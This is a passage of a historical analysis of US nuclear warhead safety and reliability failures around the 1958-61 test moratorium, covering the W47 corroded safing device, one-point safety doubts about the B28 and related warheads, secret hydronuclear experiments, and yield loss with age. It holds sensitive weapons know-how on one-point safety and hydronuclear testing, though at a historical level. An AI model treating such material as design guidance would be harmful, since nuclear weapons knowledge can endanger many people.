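The last figure is 0.75 to the sixteenth power, or about 0.01. With three-quarters of the warheads unable to detonate, a submarine would have had between two and six working warheads about six times in seven. These numbers exclude missiles that failed to launch or went off course, so the actual situation would have been somewhat worse.

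By this estimate, the submarine could still destroy four cities with four 600-kiloton explosions, but a war planner would not know which four missiles would work. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one explosion at a given target, the planner would have to aim eight missiles at it, half of those on board.

But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because the W47s failed when the same mechanism corroded in the same way, not because of unrelated flaws such as a bad weld in one warhead and a loose wire in another. Warheads built in the same months were the same age and may have shared a batch of material and a storage history. If a submarine loaded its missiles together, most of its warheads could have been in similar condition.

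In an invented example, half the submarines carry older warheads, 95 per cent of which are duds, and the other half carry newer ones, 55 per cent of which are duds. The average across the fleet is still 75 per cent. A boat with newer warheads would almost certainly have several that worked, while one with older warheads would have fewer than one on average and a 44 per cent chance of having none. A submarine picked at random would have a 22 per cent chance of having no working warhead, compared with 1 per cent if every warhead in the fleet were equally likely to be a dud.

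If all the missiles aimed at a target came from one of the older boats, adding more would then help much less than the planner expects. Eight would give about a 34 per cent chance of an explosion, rather than the expected 90. Taking one missile from each of eight submarines picked at random would restore the chance to about 90 per cent, even if the planner did not know which boats had the older warheads.

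### A new primary

Because the mechanism could not be made to work, Livermore replaced the W47's primary with one it knew to be one-point safe and certified the new design with a nuclear test. The moratorium had prevented roughly this repair in 1958. With the new primary, the warhead no longer needed a device that had to stay in place during an accident and withdraw on command.

This repair was needed because of a reliability fault that would have kept many of the warheads from exploding when used. Miller and colleagues listed it in their table of stockpile problems as an "improvement of one-point safety". The new primary did have better one-point safety than the old one without its device, but a reader who saw only the table might conclude that the Navy had been sailing with warheads liable to explode in an accident.

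Miller and colleagues gave no date for the replacement. If Schlosser was right that repairs were attempted for four years, submarines patrolled for a considerable time after the laboratory knew that many of their warheads would fail. The published accounts do not make clear how many affected warheads were at sea in any given year, or whether the Navy gave some boats better warheads than others in the meantime.

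### Two other faults in the primary

The W47 had two problems besides the stuck safing mechanism, one of which also involved corrosion. During routine maintenance, inspectors found that the fissile material itself was corroding in some warheads. Livermore prepared a warhead to imitate the damage and fired it in a nuclear test to find out how much corrosion the design could tolerate. Warheads within that limit stayed in the stockpile, and the rest were withdrawn. Without the test, the cautious course would have been to withdraw every warhead that showed any corrosion.

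The other problem was that radiation from a nuclear-armed interceptor exploding nearby could damage the warhead, even if its outer shell stayed intact. A test that exposed parts of the W47 to such effects showed that a material in the primary was vulnerable. Livermore changed the design and tested the result. Miller and colleagues said this was the only W47 fault found by a nuclear test. It mattered only against an enemy with nuclear-armed interceptors, whereas a stuck safing device would have made the warhead fail against any target.

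### Would more testing have prevented the duds?

The W47 later figured in a debate about test bans. The physicist J. W. Rosengren argued in a 1983 report that past warhead problems showed how badly a ban on underground tests would damage the stockpile. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to Rosengren's defence of that report, Ray Kidder countered that the W47 had not been adequately tested before it entered the stockpile, so its problems were weak evidence about warheads that had been. Miller and colleagues answered that experts at the time had believed each of the troubled weapons was adequately tested, and that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested".

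Neither position is entirely right about the safing device. A nuclear test of a new W47 in 1960 would probably have succeeded, as the live shot did in 1962, because the mechanism would not have had time to corrode. More tests of the W47 as Livermore built it were therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, and a success would have made everybody more confident in a warhead that was going to fail. Kidder was right that the W47 had missed tests it needed, but they were tests to develop a warhead that did not yet exist, with a primary safe enough to need no safing device, rather than a final check on the finished weapon.

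Because the corrosion was a chemical and mechanical problem, Livermore could in principle have studied it during the moratorium by storing sample mechanisms under realistic conditions and operating them at intervals. Heating the samples or exposing them to damp air might have sped up the corrosion, but only if the engineers had guessed correctly which reaction would cause the trouble. Ordinary storage was more dependable, but Livermore had only two years between the end of testing and the first patrol to design the device, build it and watch it age.

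## Why did warheads already judged safe come into doubt in 1959?

Livermore knew before the moratorium that the W47's primary was unsafe. Los Alamos, by contrast, had run one-point tests on several primaries, got good results, and put the warheads into production. In June 1959 two people at the laboratory reported that those results might be much weaker evidence of safety than everyone had assumed.

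### The Osborne–Sayer memorandum

Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer belonged to the Los Alamos group that designed primaries. The last tests before the moratorium had puzzled the group because some designs passed and others failed for reasons nobody could explain. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the halt in testing gave the designers a chance to review the data. Willard Libby had complained in 1958 that the laboratories were neglecting this kind of work. The moratorium therefore helped reveal the problem, even though it prevented the tests that would normally have been used to settle it.

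The designers had some new and more realistic models, but the alarming result came from what Osborne and Sayer called "the empirical one-dimensional method". This method calculates motion along a single line instead of through the whole assembly, and takes some of its numbers from past experiments because theory cannot supply them. It cannot reproduce a lopsided detonation in any detail, but it can show which changes make a large difference. The group also ran experiments at Los Alamos that involved no nuclear reaction.

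The work suggested that a design's safety depended critically on the exact point where its explosive began to detonate. A design that passed a test at one point could therefore still fail at another. This explained some of the failures of autumn 1958, but it also cast doubt on the designs that had passed. Osborne and Sayer thought the result "of such a grave nature" that they had to report it. They warned that several systems in the stockpile, or about to enter it, "may not be one-point safe".

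They had found a reason to doubt the warheads but had not proved that any of them was unsafe, and neither calculations nor non-nuclear experiments could settle the question. Although the method was crude, the result deserved attention because it explained test results that had previously made no sense.

The starting point can matter so much because a chain reaction grows by multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the energy released doubles with each generation of fissions, and a detonation at one point yields exactly the permitted four pounds before the reaction dies out. If a detonation at another point lets the reaction run for ten more generations, the yield will be about a thousand times larger, or roughly two tons. Passing a test at one point, even comfortably, is therefore poor evidence that a warhead would pass at another.

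### Four systems and a shared primary

The memorandum cast doubt on four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958. Thorn and Westervelt do not name them, but one was almost certainly the B28, a thermonuclear bomb carried by the long-range bombers of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command. They mention that weapons of an affected type fell in the 1966 B-52 crash at Palomares, Spain, and the bombs in that accident were B28s.

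At least two other warheads, including the W49, drew on the B28's nuclear design. Engineers had first planned to put a warhead called the XW-35 on the Atlas, Titan, Thor and Jupiter missiles. According to Stevens, they had dropped it by early 1958 because tests in 1957 indicated nuclear safety problems. They adapted the nuclear part of the B28 instead to make the W49. The W49's safety came into question little more than a year later.

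The other warhead was the W40, which armed the BOMARC anti-aircraft missile. Maloney (2014) wrote in *Secrets of the BOMARC* that the W40's primary was based on the B28's. He speculates in much of the article about what else the W40 might have contained, but he treats the link to the B28 as known, and other published descriptions agree.

Using one primary in several warheads saved development work and let a laboratory reuse test results, but an error in those results could affect all of those warheads. If the B28's primary was unsafe at some untested point, the W49 and the W40 were probably unsafe there too, unless changes to the primary or the parts around it had removed the problem.

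### What the armed forces did

The military responded immediately. According to Thorn and Westervelt, production stopped in some cases and handling procedures became severely restrictive. According to later accounts, Strategic Air Command also put missions in Europe on hold, and the restrictions in effect grounded the B28. Thorn and Westervelt mention neither, so both claims should count as unconfirmed.

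They are plausible, though, because grounding the bombs would have been a sensible stopgap. A primary that fails the one-point requirement is dangerous only if something sets off its explosive by accident, and a plane crash was among the most likely causes. Keeping the bombs out of the air would have removed much of the danger, and they would still have worked if needed in a war.

The limits on loading, moving or flying bombs still interfered with Strategic Air Command's ground alert. By Stevens's account, the command had recently begun to keep part of its force on alert, with the bombers fuelled and loaded around the clock. The alert was useful only if those bombers could leave quickly.

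The W40 was not one of the four systems, because it had not entered service in 1958, but it fits the warning about warheads that were about to enter service. Published summaries say that production began in June 1959, the month of the memorandum. The warhead reportedly left service in August because of a significant safety problem and returned in September with a temporary fix. One chronology of American warheads says the W40 entered the stockpile in September 1959, which is consistent with a release that month but does not confirm the August withdrawal.

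It is also unclear what the August problem was. The timing suggests a connection with the memorandum, but according to the same summaries, the W40's one-point problem was discovered only in 1960. The August withdrawal may therefore have been a precaution against a suspected fault that experiments later confirmed, or it may have concerned something else.

The withdrawal, if it happened, would have had little effect on air defence. The first BOMARC squadron, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, became operational in September 1959, but the Air Force did not allow crews to put nuclear warheads on the missiles until April 1960. Ray's Air Force history, *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, attributes part of the delay to a safety review group, which had objected that nothing would hold a missile in place if its booster ignited by accident while it lay in its shelter.

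### Why a few passes proved little

Nobody could have established the safety of a primary by counting successful tests. Suppose a laboratory fires ten independent tests of a design and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) to the tenth power, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent. Statisticians call this value of p the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. A design that fails one time in four would still pass ten tests in a row a little more than 5 per cent of the time.

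| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The 60,000 tests in the table correspond to the highest risk that military requirements allowed for the first sealed-pit weapons, and the three million to the 1968 standard. Three million tests would take almost 11,000 years at the rate of Hardtack II, the hurried 1958 Nevada series, which had 37 detonations in seven weeks.

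The table overstates how much a small set of tests can show, because it treats each test as an independent trial, which one-point tests mostly are not. Detonating the same design at the same point again should give nearly the same result, so a second pass adds very little evidence of safety. Most of the uncertainty is about where an accident will start the detonation.

If a primary were unsafe at 5 per cent of the points where an accident might set off its explosive, ten tests at random points would miss the fault about 60 per cent of the time. A single test at one of the unsafe points would reveal it, but ten tests at the same safe point would always miss it, however consistent the results.

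Designers therefore look for the point where a detonation would produce the highest yield. If the primary passes there, it should pass everywhere else, so one shot can replace thousands. But designers have to find that point using a physical model of how the detonation travels and what it does to the fissile material. If the model is wrong, the primary could pass the test and still fail at another point.

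The designers of 1958 had such a model, even if they did not think of it that way. Thorn and Westervelt do not record whether the designers believed they had already chosen the worst point or thought the choice of point made little difference. Either belief would have led them to treat a pass at one point as a pass for the whole primary, which the reanalysis suggested was wrong. The doubts of 1959 came from incomplete understanding of a weapon's physical behaviour, which Miller and colleagues later listed as one of the causes of stockpile problems, alongside ageing, safety concerns and environmental effects.

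Unlike the corrosion in the W47, this error could have shown up in further tests, but only if the laboratory had varied the point where the detonation started. Repeated tests from the same point would have made the designers more confident without making the warheads safer.

### What the safety reviews examined

The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission had been building a system of formal safety reviews since 1957. It began with Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia and then Secretary of the Air Force. According to Stevens, Quarles was reportedly worried about the W25, a sealed-pit warhead for an air-defence rocket to be carried by fighter aircraft. In February 1957 a board of military officers under a Navy captain, William Klee, began to study 14 weapon projects with sealed pits. The board finished in less than seven weeks and made 18 recommendations, some of which called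 for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. Some people at Sandia accused the board of "nit-picking", but Sandia spent a year working on remedies with the two nuclear laboratories.

The Air Force set up a permanent safety study group within two months of Klee's report. The group examined whole weapon systems, including the aircraft or missile, test equipment, crews and procedures, and had completed about 70 studies or reviews by June 1960. That month the Defense Department extended the practice to all the services through a directive that the Atomic Energy Commission had helped draft. The directive's first standard required each system to have "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear yield if a weapon was in an accident or a crew jettisoned it.

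These reviews did find real hazards, such as the missing restraints on BOMARC. In a January 1958 study of the W49, the Air Force group also pointed out that a knowledgeable person could deliberately detonate the warhead. The group was inclined to rely on guards and fences, but engineers at Sandia instead added a switch that responds to the forces of flight, so that the warhead could not arm itself on the ground.

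The laboratories' joint report of February 1959 examined design in more detail. Quarles had asked for it in July 1957, and Carl Carlson, an engineer at Sandia, prepared it by studying past accidents. He concluded that the best opportunities for making weapons safer were in their electrical systems. One of his concerns was the control box that bomber crews used to arm their bombs, which required only two simple switching operations. Sandia proposed a better box and a second switch, so that another crew member would have to agree to arm the bomb.

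Carlson's concern about electrical arming was reasonable. In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two thermonuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs were set to "safe", but according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), the crash set off mechanical actions that a person normally had to perform, and both bombs began the sequence leading towards detonation.

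But electrical safety is enough only if the primary is inherently one-point safe, as Sandia Corporation acknowledged in its 1961 report. No switch could prevent a nuclear yield if a crash set off the explosive at a vulnerable point. Some of Carlson's colleagues found his conclusion hard to accept, and the report took about a year to coordinate. Livermore was then arguing for mechanical safing, the more cautious choice on this question despite the W47's later trouble.

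A rule for storing weapons depended on the same assumption. In 1958 a joint board of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission limited how much plutonium could be kept together in open storage. Its advisers had worked out how much plutonium dust a person 600 metres away might inhale if the explosive in every weapon in a group detonated at once. They did not consider a nuclear explosion. Neither Los Alamos nor Livermore chose to join the advisers' working group.

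### Could a review have caught the error?

The review groups were poorly placed to question the one-point tests. In January 1958 the Air Force group's members came from six Air Force commands or offices, the Pentagon's nuclear weapons agency, the Atomic Energy Commission's Albuquerque office and Sandia. None represented the nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, although the commission's member could ask them for advice. Stevens explained that Sandia analysed the electrical system for the group, while one of the nuclear laboratories analysed the features that made the nuclear part safe. The groups therefore depended on the people who had designed the primaries and chosen the tests to judge whether a primary was one-point safe.

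A warhead's safety judgment could reach the operating commands as little more than a label. Ray described the W40 as having a "one-point" safety feature, and explained that its fissile material was sealed in a container and that only a deliberate sequence of actions could cause a full nuclear explosion. This describes a sealed pit with safe electrical arming, but omits what happens when the explosive detonates at one point, which was the property in doubt.

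An outsider could still have asked where the detonation had started in each test and how the designers knew that no other point was worse. Neither question required a computer or a new theory. The joint report was probably the best opportunity to ask them, because specialists from all three laboratories worked on it. Livermore's designers in particular knew enough to challenge a test point chosen at Los Alamos.

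Answering the second question would have been much harder. Los Alamos did not reach even a provisional answer until months into the moratorium, and it had the results of Hardtack II to work from. A review in early 1958 would have had fewer puzzling failures to explain and no adequate method of calculation. Realistically, it could at most have made the laboratories admit that they did not know the worst point. If they had done so before 31 October 1958, they could have used some of the remaining shots in Nevada to fire the same primary at different points. By June 1959 they needed the president's permission even for experiments far smaller than a nuclear test.

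## How were the doubts examined while nuclear tests were suspended?

Los Alamos examined the warheads in doubt with hydronuclear experiments, which use too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower approved them secretly, on the understanding that they were not nuclear weapon tests, and the first took place in January 1960. The experiments led to the repair of one important weapon and showed that another could not safely go into production.

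### The choices in August 1959

That summer a panel of scientists and officials under James McRae studied what the country would gain from more nuclear tests. Its members included Bradbury, Teller and Starbird. Kistiakowsky, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, presented its report to senior officials in August. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, he described three ways to deal with the safety question:

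- Los Alamos could fire the primaries underground exactly as built. This would be quick, and a safe primary would give no nuclear yield, but an unsafe one would cause a nuclear explosion during the moratorium.
- It could fire versions with less plutonium, designed to stay below a fixed limit such as one pound of high explosive. This would take longer but would probably reveal more.
- It could fire nothing and rely on better calculations.

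Most of the panel believed that experiments were essential. The dissenters, mainly from Los Alamos, thought careful calculations would answer the question just as well. The laboratory's newest results also looked more reassuring than the earlier ones that had caused concern. Kistiakowsky added that no test could prove a warhead absolutely safe.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were less patient and asked for safety tests as soon as possible after 31 October 1959, when the president's original one-year suspension would end. McElroy forwarded their memorandum to Eisenhower that month. The restrictions on the suspect weapons were reducing the readiness of both strategic and tactical forces. The government had also repeatedly assured the public and its allies that American weapons were one-point safe, and the chiefs feared that the United States could lose its overseas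 storage bases if a rumour to the contrary leaked out.

On 26 August Los Alamos proposed experiments with reduced amounts of fissile material. According to Thorn and Westervelt, each series would begin where no nuclear reaction was possible and proceed in small steps until the instruments detected one. It would end before the energy released reached an agreed limit. Officials called this the "creep" method. The designers would use the results to estimate how the complete primary would behave if its explosive detonated at the same point. Each detonation point and each weapon would need its own series.

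The energy limit applied only to the experiment, so the team could keep every release tiny and still conclude that the warhead was unsafe.

### Five months to the first experiment

Bradbury made the proposal conditional on his staff being sure that the work was honest and did not conflict with government policy, and that Eisenhower himself understood its "full implications", whether or not the government announced it. Less than a year earlier, Bradbury had argued that a safety shot with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium. The new experiments would have far lower yields than those he had been discussing then, but a few might release some fission energy, so he had reason to want the president's explicit agreement.

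Eisenhower discussed safety tests with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, around the beginning of September. Macmillan and his foreign secretary thought the United States would be fully justified in conducting them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Eisenhower went along with the plan. His Secretary of State, Christian Herter, suggested that if an experiment caused a detectable atomic explosion, the government could tell the public it was "an accident".

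Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the details later that month, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Thomas Gates of the Defense Department proposed a limit of about one pound. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was not certain that the laboratory could control the energy so precisely, but thought it could stay within a few pounds. He expected 25 to 30 experiments.

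They also had to choose a site. Reporters watched the Nevada test site closely, and Douglas Dillon of the State Department thought experiments there would look like weapon tests. At Los Alamos, the experiments could pass as the ordinary explosions the laboratory set off every day. McCone worried that plutonium left underground at Los Alamos might seep into the groundwater over a large area. Gates replied that most of the commission's people seemed unconcerned about this remote possibility, and Eisenhower decided against Nevada.

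Kistiakowsky asked whether the experiments could take place inside a large steel ball at Los Alamos, which would have contained the plutonium. McCone said that there would be too many shots and that cleaning the ball between them would take too long.

Much of the conversation was about what to call the experiments. Dillon objected to "safety tests" because the name would alarm world opinion. Eisenhower wanted to avoid both "weapons" and "tests" and saw no need for a public statement, since laboratory experiments went on all the time. The government still prepared an announcement in case it needed one.

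In early November Eisenhower told the commission to go as far as it could without risking a nuclear explosion, and then come back to him. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* from that month also records that Kistiakowsky told him the safety problem was "probably not of tremendous importance", whereas the Joint Chiefs had called for tests as an urgent necessity. After Kistiakowsky explained how a nuclear accident could happen, Eisenhower remarked that the possibility seemed greater than he had realised.

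By December Los Alamos still had not fired anything. At a meeting under Vice President Richard Nixon, Gates complained that there was always a reason to wait, such as Khrushchev's visit to the United States or Eisenhower's travels abroad. Herter blamed the Defense Department, which he suspected of holding back the experiments to strengthen its case for resuming full tests. Gates denied this. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, McCone then said that the resistance came from his own commission. He expected the press to find out about the experiments and call them weapon tests, which would help Soviet propaganda as much as a real resumption would. He opposed starting them under the existing moratorium.

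McCone's objection applied only until the end of the year, when Eisenhower's public promise expired. On 18 December McCone wrote to the president that Los Alamos would be ready in early January, recommended approval and gave the maximum nuclear yield as one pound. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December confirmed the president's approval and stated that, for the purposes of the moratorium, such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

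The moratorium formally expired the same day. McCone later noted in *Memorandum for the Files by McCone* that he agreed with the president that technically none existed after that. The ruling still mattered because Eisenhower had promised to announce any resumption of weapon tests in advance. If the experiments had counted as weapon tests, keeping them secret would have broken that promise.

### Were they really not weapon tests?

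The small size of the releases is the best argument for the ruling. The one-pound limit was a quarter of what the one-point safety standard allowed in an accident. Thorn and Westervelt acknowledged that nobody had officially defined a nuclear explosion, but suggested that its fission energy should, weight for weight, be at least comparable to that of high explosive. None of the experiments met that definition.

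The purpose of the work also counted in its favour, because Los Alamos was checking weapons that the armed forces already had. Eisenhower had said publicly that laboratory experiments would continue, and Kistiakowsky thought it would be intellectually honest to call the firings experiments, provided that the designers had strict orders to avoid any possibility of an explosion. Herbert Scoville, who attended some of the 1959 meetings for the Central Intelligence Agency and later opposed nuclear testing, also accepted that they were not bomb tests, because he believed they had no nuclear yield. Some did have a slight yield.

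Gates wanted the experiments to go ahead but thought they raised a problem of "definition within a definition", namely whether any release of nuclear energy amounted to weapon testing. Writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) classed hydronuclear experiments as nuclear weapon tests in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*. They wanted a future test ban to prohibit the experiments, partly because these can help to develop weapons as well as check their safety. They concluded that at least one of the Los Alamos experiments appeared to have been for a new low-yield tactical warhead.

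The limit was also somewhat arbitrary. Eisenhower's government settled on one pound. In the late 1970s, Jimmy Carter's administration decided that a proposed test ban should permit experiments of up to 100 pounds, and by 1995 the United States was proposing a limit of four pounds.

The ruling was reasonable for the safety experiments, because Eisenhower was interpreting his own promise, not a treaty, and the energy releases were far too small to count as what people normally meant by a nuclear test. It is harder to justify for an experiment that served a new weapon. The secrecy was also a weakness, because the Soviet Union could not judge whether the experiments were as harmless as the Americans believed. Soviet scientists carried out small experiments of their own, some of which may have been much larger than the American ones. Cochran and Paine cited Russian sources for numerous Soviet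 experiments with yields below 100 kilograms of TNT, but nobody had disclosed their dates.

### Thirty-five experiments

Los Alamos fired the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and eight more by 11 February, using each result to plan the next. A shorter series on the same weapon followed and ended on 15 March. It addressed the main worry of 1959, the choice of detonation point, by starting the detonation at a different point. The team then moved to a second weapon from the stockpile.

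By 1 April it had answered the most urgent safety questions. This took about eleven weeks, after a wait of almost twenty weeks between the proposal and the first shot. Politics caused only part of that wait. Many of the laboratory's test specialists had moved to other work during the moratorium, so Los Alamos had to assemble a new team and prepare an unused site.

The next experiments measured how fissile metals behave under high pressure, because poor data on this had made one-point safety hard to calculate. The team then examined a weapon that was about to enter production, and got what Thorn and Westervelt called "notably discouraging results". By the time the programme ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, Los Alamos had carried out 35 experiments and Livermore had conducted a smaller number in Nevada. The number, yields and purpose of Livermore's experiments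 were still secret in 1995.

| Los Alamos experiments | Largest fission energy release, in pounds of high explosive |
|---|---|
| First safety experiments, to 1 April 1960 | About 0.001 |
| Behaviour of fissile metals | About 0.001 |
| Weapon about to enter production | About 0.01 |
| Modified unboosted weapon, June 1961 | 0.4 |

The last experiment in the table came closest to the one-pound limit, releasing about forty times as much energy as the one on the weapon about to enter production. It may be the one that Cochran and Paine linked to a new tactical warhead, but they did not date that experiment. All these releases were tiny compared with the 115 tons, or 230,000 pounds, from the Neptune safety experiment in 1958. Only a few of the 35 experiments reached the point at which a chain reaction can sustain itself.

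McCone had been too pessimistic about publicity. Hardly anybody outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Kistiakowsky described it in his memoir in 1976.

### One weapon repaired, another delayed

The first weapon Los Alamos examined was almost certainly the B28 bomb. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the bombs in the 1966 Palomares crash had already received the repair that came out of this work, and those bombs were B28s. The experiments showed that the bomb needed a safer version of its primary. Normally the laboratory would have needed a full nuclear test of that version.

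Fortunately, Los Alamos had already put the safer version through a full nuclear test well before the moratorium, so the Atomic Energy Commission could retrofit the stockpiled bombs and change those still in production without guessing at their yield. Thorn and Westervelt do not explain why the laboratory had first chosen the less safe version, or say whether the W49 and W40, which drew on the B28's design, received the same change.

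Los Alamos could use the experiments to specify a one-point-safe design for the weapon about to enter production, but it had never tested that design and did not know its yield. The weapon was delayed until well after nuclear testing resumed in 1961. The laboratory needed a long series of those tests to develop a version that was both safe and powerful enough, so the moratorium design was probably not ready to build.

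The published accounts do not identify the Los Alamos weapon, but it was not the W47, which was Livermore's. Both laboratories had an unsafe primary and no tested replacement. Livermore used a mechanical safing device and kept to the Navy's schedule, while the Los Alamos weapon was late. Thorn and Westervelt wrote that such a device was not feasible in some important cases, but they did not say whether the Los Alamos weapon was one of them.

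No number of hydronuclear experiments could have replaced the missing full test. In a boosted primary, the fusion reaction begins only after fission has released a great deal of energy. A hydronuclear experiment stops long before that, so it cannot show whether boosting will work, how large the yield will be, or whether the primary will set off the rest of the weapon.

The method also gave only indirect evidence of safety. The designers had to infer how the real primary would behave from a weakened version, and they had to choose the right detonation points. Trying more than one point reduced the chance of missing a dangerous one but did not eliminate it.

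### Did the retrofit prevent a nuclear explosion at Palomares?

In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four B28 bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the high explosive in one bomb detonated on impact; in other accounts, it detonated in two. The explosion scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt claim that the retrofit had cut the risk of a significant nuclear yield more than a thousandfold.

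They give no calculation or data to support this figure, so readers cannot check it from what they published. As Los Alamos scientists they could have known the secret results, so the claim deserves some weight. The figure is also a ratio, so the old bomb's risk depends on the retrofitted bomb's. If the retrofitted bomb had a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield when its explosive detonated, the old one's chance would have been more than one in a thousand. If the retrofitted bomb's chance was one in 10,000, the old one's would have been more than one in ten.

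The Palomares accident does little to settle the matter. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear yield, the old bomb would almost certainly have produced none in such a detonation either. The accident is therefore almost as consistent with a much smaller improvement as with the one claimed.

Even without the hydronuclear programme, Los Alamos would probably have made the same repair well before the 1966 crash. It already suspected the B28's primary and had a tested replacement, so it would probably have checked the old version soon after nuclear testing resumed in September 1961. The programme's more certain benefit came in 1960 and 1961, when the bombs were in service and Los Alamos had no other permitted experiment that could show they needed the change.

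## What did renewed testing find in the other new warheads?

Besides the W47 and the B28, seven warheads that entered the stockpile between 1961 and 1963 had faults that took nuclear tests to find or correct. One, the W52, gave too little yield because its designers had changed its explosive without a nuclear test. Two others, the W45 and the B43, gave only about half their expected yield under aged conditions, and Los Alamos worried that several similar weapons would do the same. Five of the seven had primaries that were not one-point safe. Most public information about these cases comes from Miller and colleagues, who gave each a paragraph or two.

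### A new explosive for the W52

The W52 was a thermonuclear warhead for the Army's Sergeant, a short-range missile. It was nearly ready for production in 1959 when two explosions at Los Alamos killed six people, two in a drilling accident and four at the Burning Ground, where the laboratory destroyed waste explosive. Someone suggested written operating procedures after the first accident, but the laboratory did not insist on them until after the second. In *A Working Man's Analysis of Incidents and Accidents with Explosives*, a 1998 review of the laboratory's accidents, Ramsay and Goldie connected both explosions with the development of a new high-energy explosive. The W52's primary used the same type of explosive, which proved easier to detonate by accident than anyone had expected.

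Los Alamos switched the W52 to a safer, less sensitive explosive that was also somewhat less energetic. The change was sensible even without a test, because the old explosive would have endangered the workers who made the warheads and the soldiers who handled them. But a weaker explosive can leave the primary unable to set off the rest of the weapon. During the moratorium, Los Alamos could check for this only with computer calculations and hydrodynamic experiments, which show how the explosive moves the parts of a primary without setting off a nuclear explosion.

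American testing resumed in September 1961, seven months before the W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962. According to Miller and colleagues, Los Alamos did not test the warhead at once because its scientists had great confidence in their redesign. Cochran, Arkin and colleagues (1987), in *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, counted 98 American tests in 1962, more than in any other year up to 1985, as the government prepared for a ban on atmospheric tests. They also wrote that warheads were only occasionally tested to confirm their yield around the time they entered the stockpile, so skipping such a test was not unusual. Still, a programme of that size could probably have included a test of the W52, which had never been fired with its new explosive.

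When Los Alamos finally tested the W52, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. The designers reworked it and successfully tested the new version in a nuclear test within three months of the failure. Other accounts date the failure to 1963, which would mean the Army had been relying on duds for at least eight months. Published summaries put total production at about 300 warheads in three versions, of which the first two were essentially duds.

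The moratorium prevented Los Alamos from testing the W52 with its new explosive, but it had ended by the time the Army received the untested warhead. The repair took less than half the time between the resumption of testing and the W52's entry into the stockpile. If Los Alamos had tested a W52 in the autumn of 1961, it might have delivered a working warhead close to the original date.

The W52 is therefore good evidence for Kidder's claim in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* that the W45, W47 and W52 were inadequately tested. If experts at the time thought otherwise, as Miller and colleagues maintained, they must have believed that the new version did not need its own test.

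### Warheads that lost yield with age

The W45 was a small warhead for the Navy's Terrier missile, the Army's Little John missile and a demolition charge. Livermore developed it partly during the moratorium, and it entered the stockpile in 1962. After the moratorium, the laboratory tested one in an aged condition, and it produced half the expected yield.

Miller and colleagues blamed radioactive decay in a component they did not name. Tritium is the most likely candidate, because it decays by a little over 5 per cent a year. Cochran and colleagues noted that the military regularly received fresh tritium containers to replace those whose contents had decayed too far. The rate of decay was easy to calculate or measure, but Livermore had misjudged how the decay would affect a sensitive weapon.

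For many targets, losing half the yield reduces the damage by less than half. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so this distance falls by about 21 per cent and the damaged area by 37 per cent. The loss could matter much more in a thermonuclear weapon, where a weakened primary may fail to set off the second stage. The laboratories also had to find out how much more yield a warhead might lose as it aged further.

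Livermore needed five nuclear tests to establish the yields of the different W45 versions and change their maintenance. The W45 had a second ageing problem: its explosive permanently changed shape over time. Livermore modified the explosive and used another nuclear test to certify the new design.

Los Alamos fired an aged B43, a thermonuclear bomb for both battlefield and long-range use, to find out whether the bombs could stay in service longer. It also gave half its expected yield. After more tests and theoretical work, the laboratory set suitable maintenance procedures for older bombs.

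The B43 result was especially alarming because it applied to every similar weapon in the stockpile. These included the B28 and W49, which shared a nuclear design, and the W44, W50, B57 and W59. Miller and colleagues reported a loss of half the yield only for the W45 and B43, so the others did not necessarily lose as much. Los Alamos fired an aged warhead to certify the existing maintenance procedure for the B28 and W49, and later revised the procedure as it learned more.

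Military planners could not rely on the usual remedy of replacing a faulty warhead with a different type, because the replacement might well have had the same fault. The affected warheads armed bombers, anti-aircraft missiles, anti-submarine rockets and several kinds of ballistic missile. Both laboratories had designed some of them, so having a second design team had not prevented the problem.

The moratorium is hard to blame for the underlying mistake. Los Alamos had developed and tested the B28 before the halt, yet the B28 needed the same checks as the later warheads. The United States also had little experience with old warheads. By 1958 it had retired 11 designs, at an average age of less than four and a half years, and most of the early designs were simpler than the new boosted ones. A test of a newly built W45 would probably have gone well and revealed nothing about ageing. Livermore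 could perhaps have tested one with artificially aged parts before the W45 entered service, but its scientists saw no reason to expect trouble.

The halt may have delayed the discovery, but probably not by much, because the first boosted thermonuclear weapons were only about three years old when testing resumed. A longer moratorium would have been more dangerous. Miller and colleagues thought the maintenance rules might then have kept warheads in service beyond their useful lives, and without nuclear tests no one could have directly detected the loss of yield.

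### Five primaries that were not one-point safe

In 1961 Los Alamos concluded that the B43's primary was not one-point safe "under all conditions". According to published lists of American warheads, production had begun that April, so the bomb was entering the stockpile at about the time its designers came to doubt its safety. Miller and colleagues did not explain what changed the designers' minds. If the designers reached their conclusion before testing resumed in September, they must have relied on calculations, older test results or the hydronuclear experiments.

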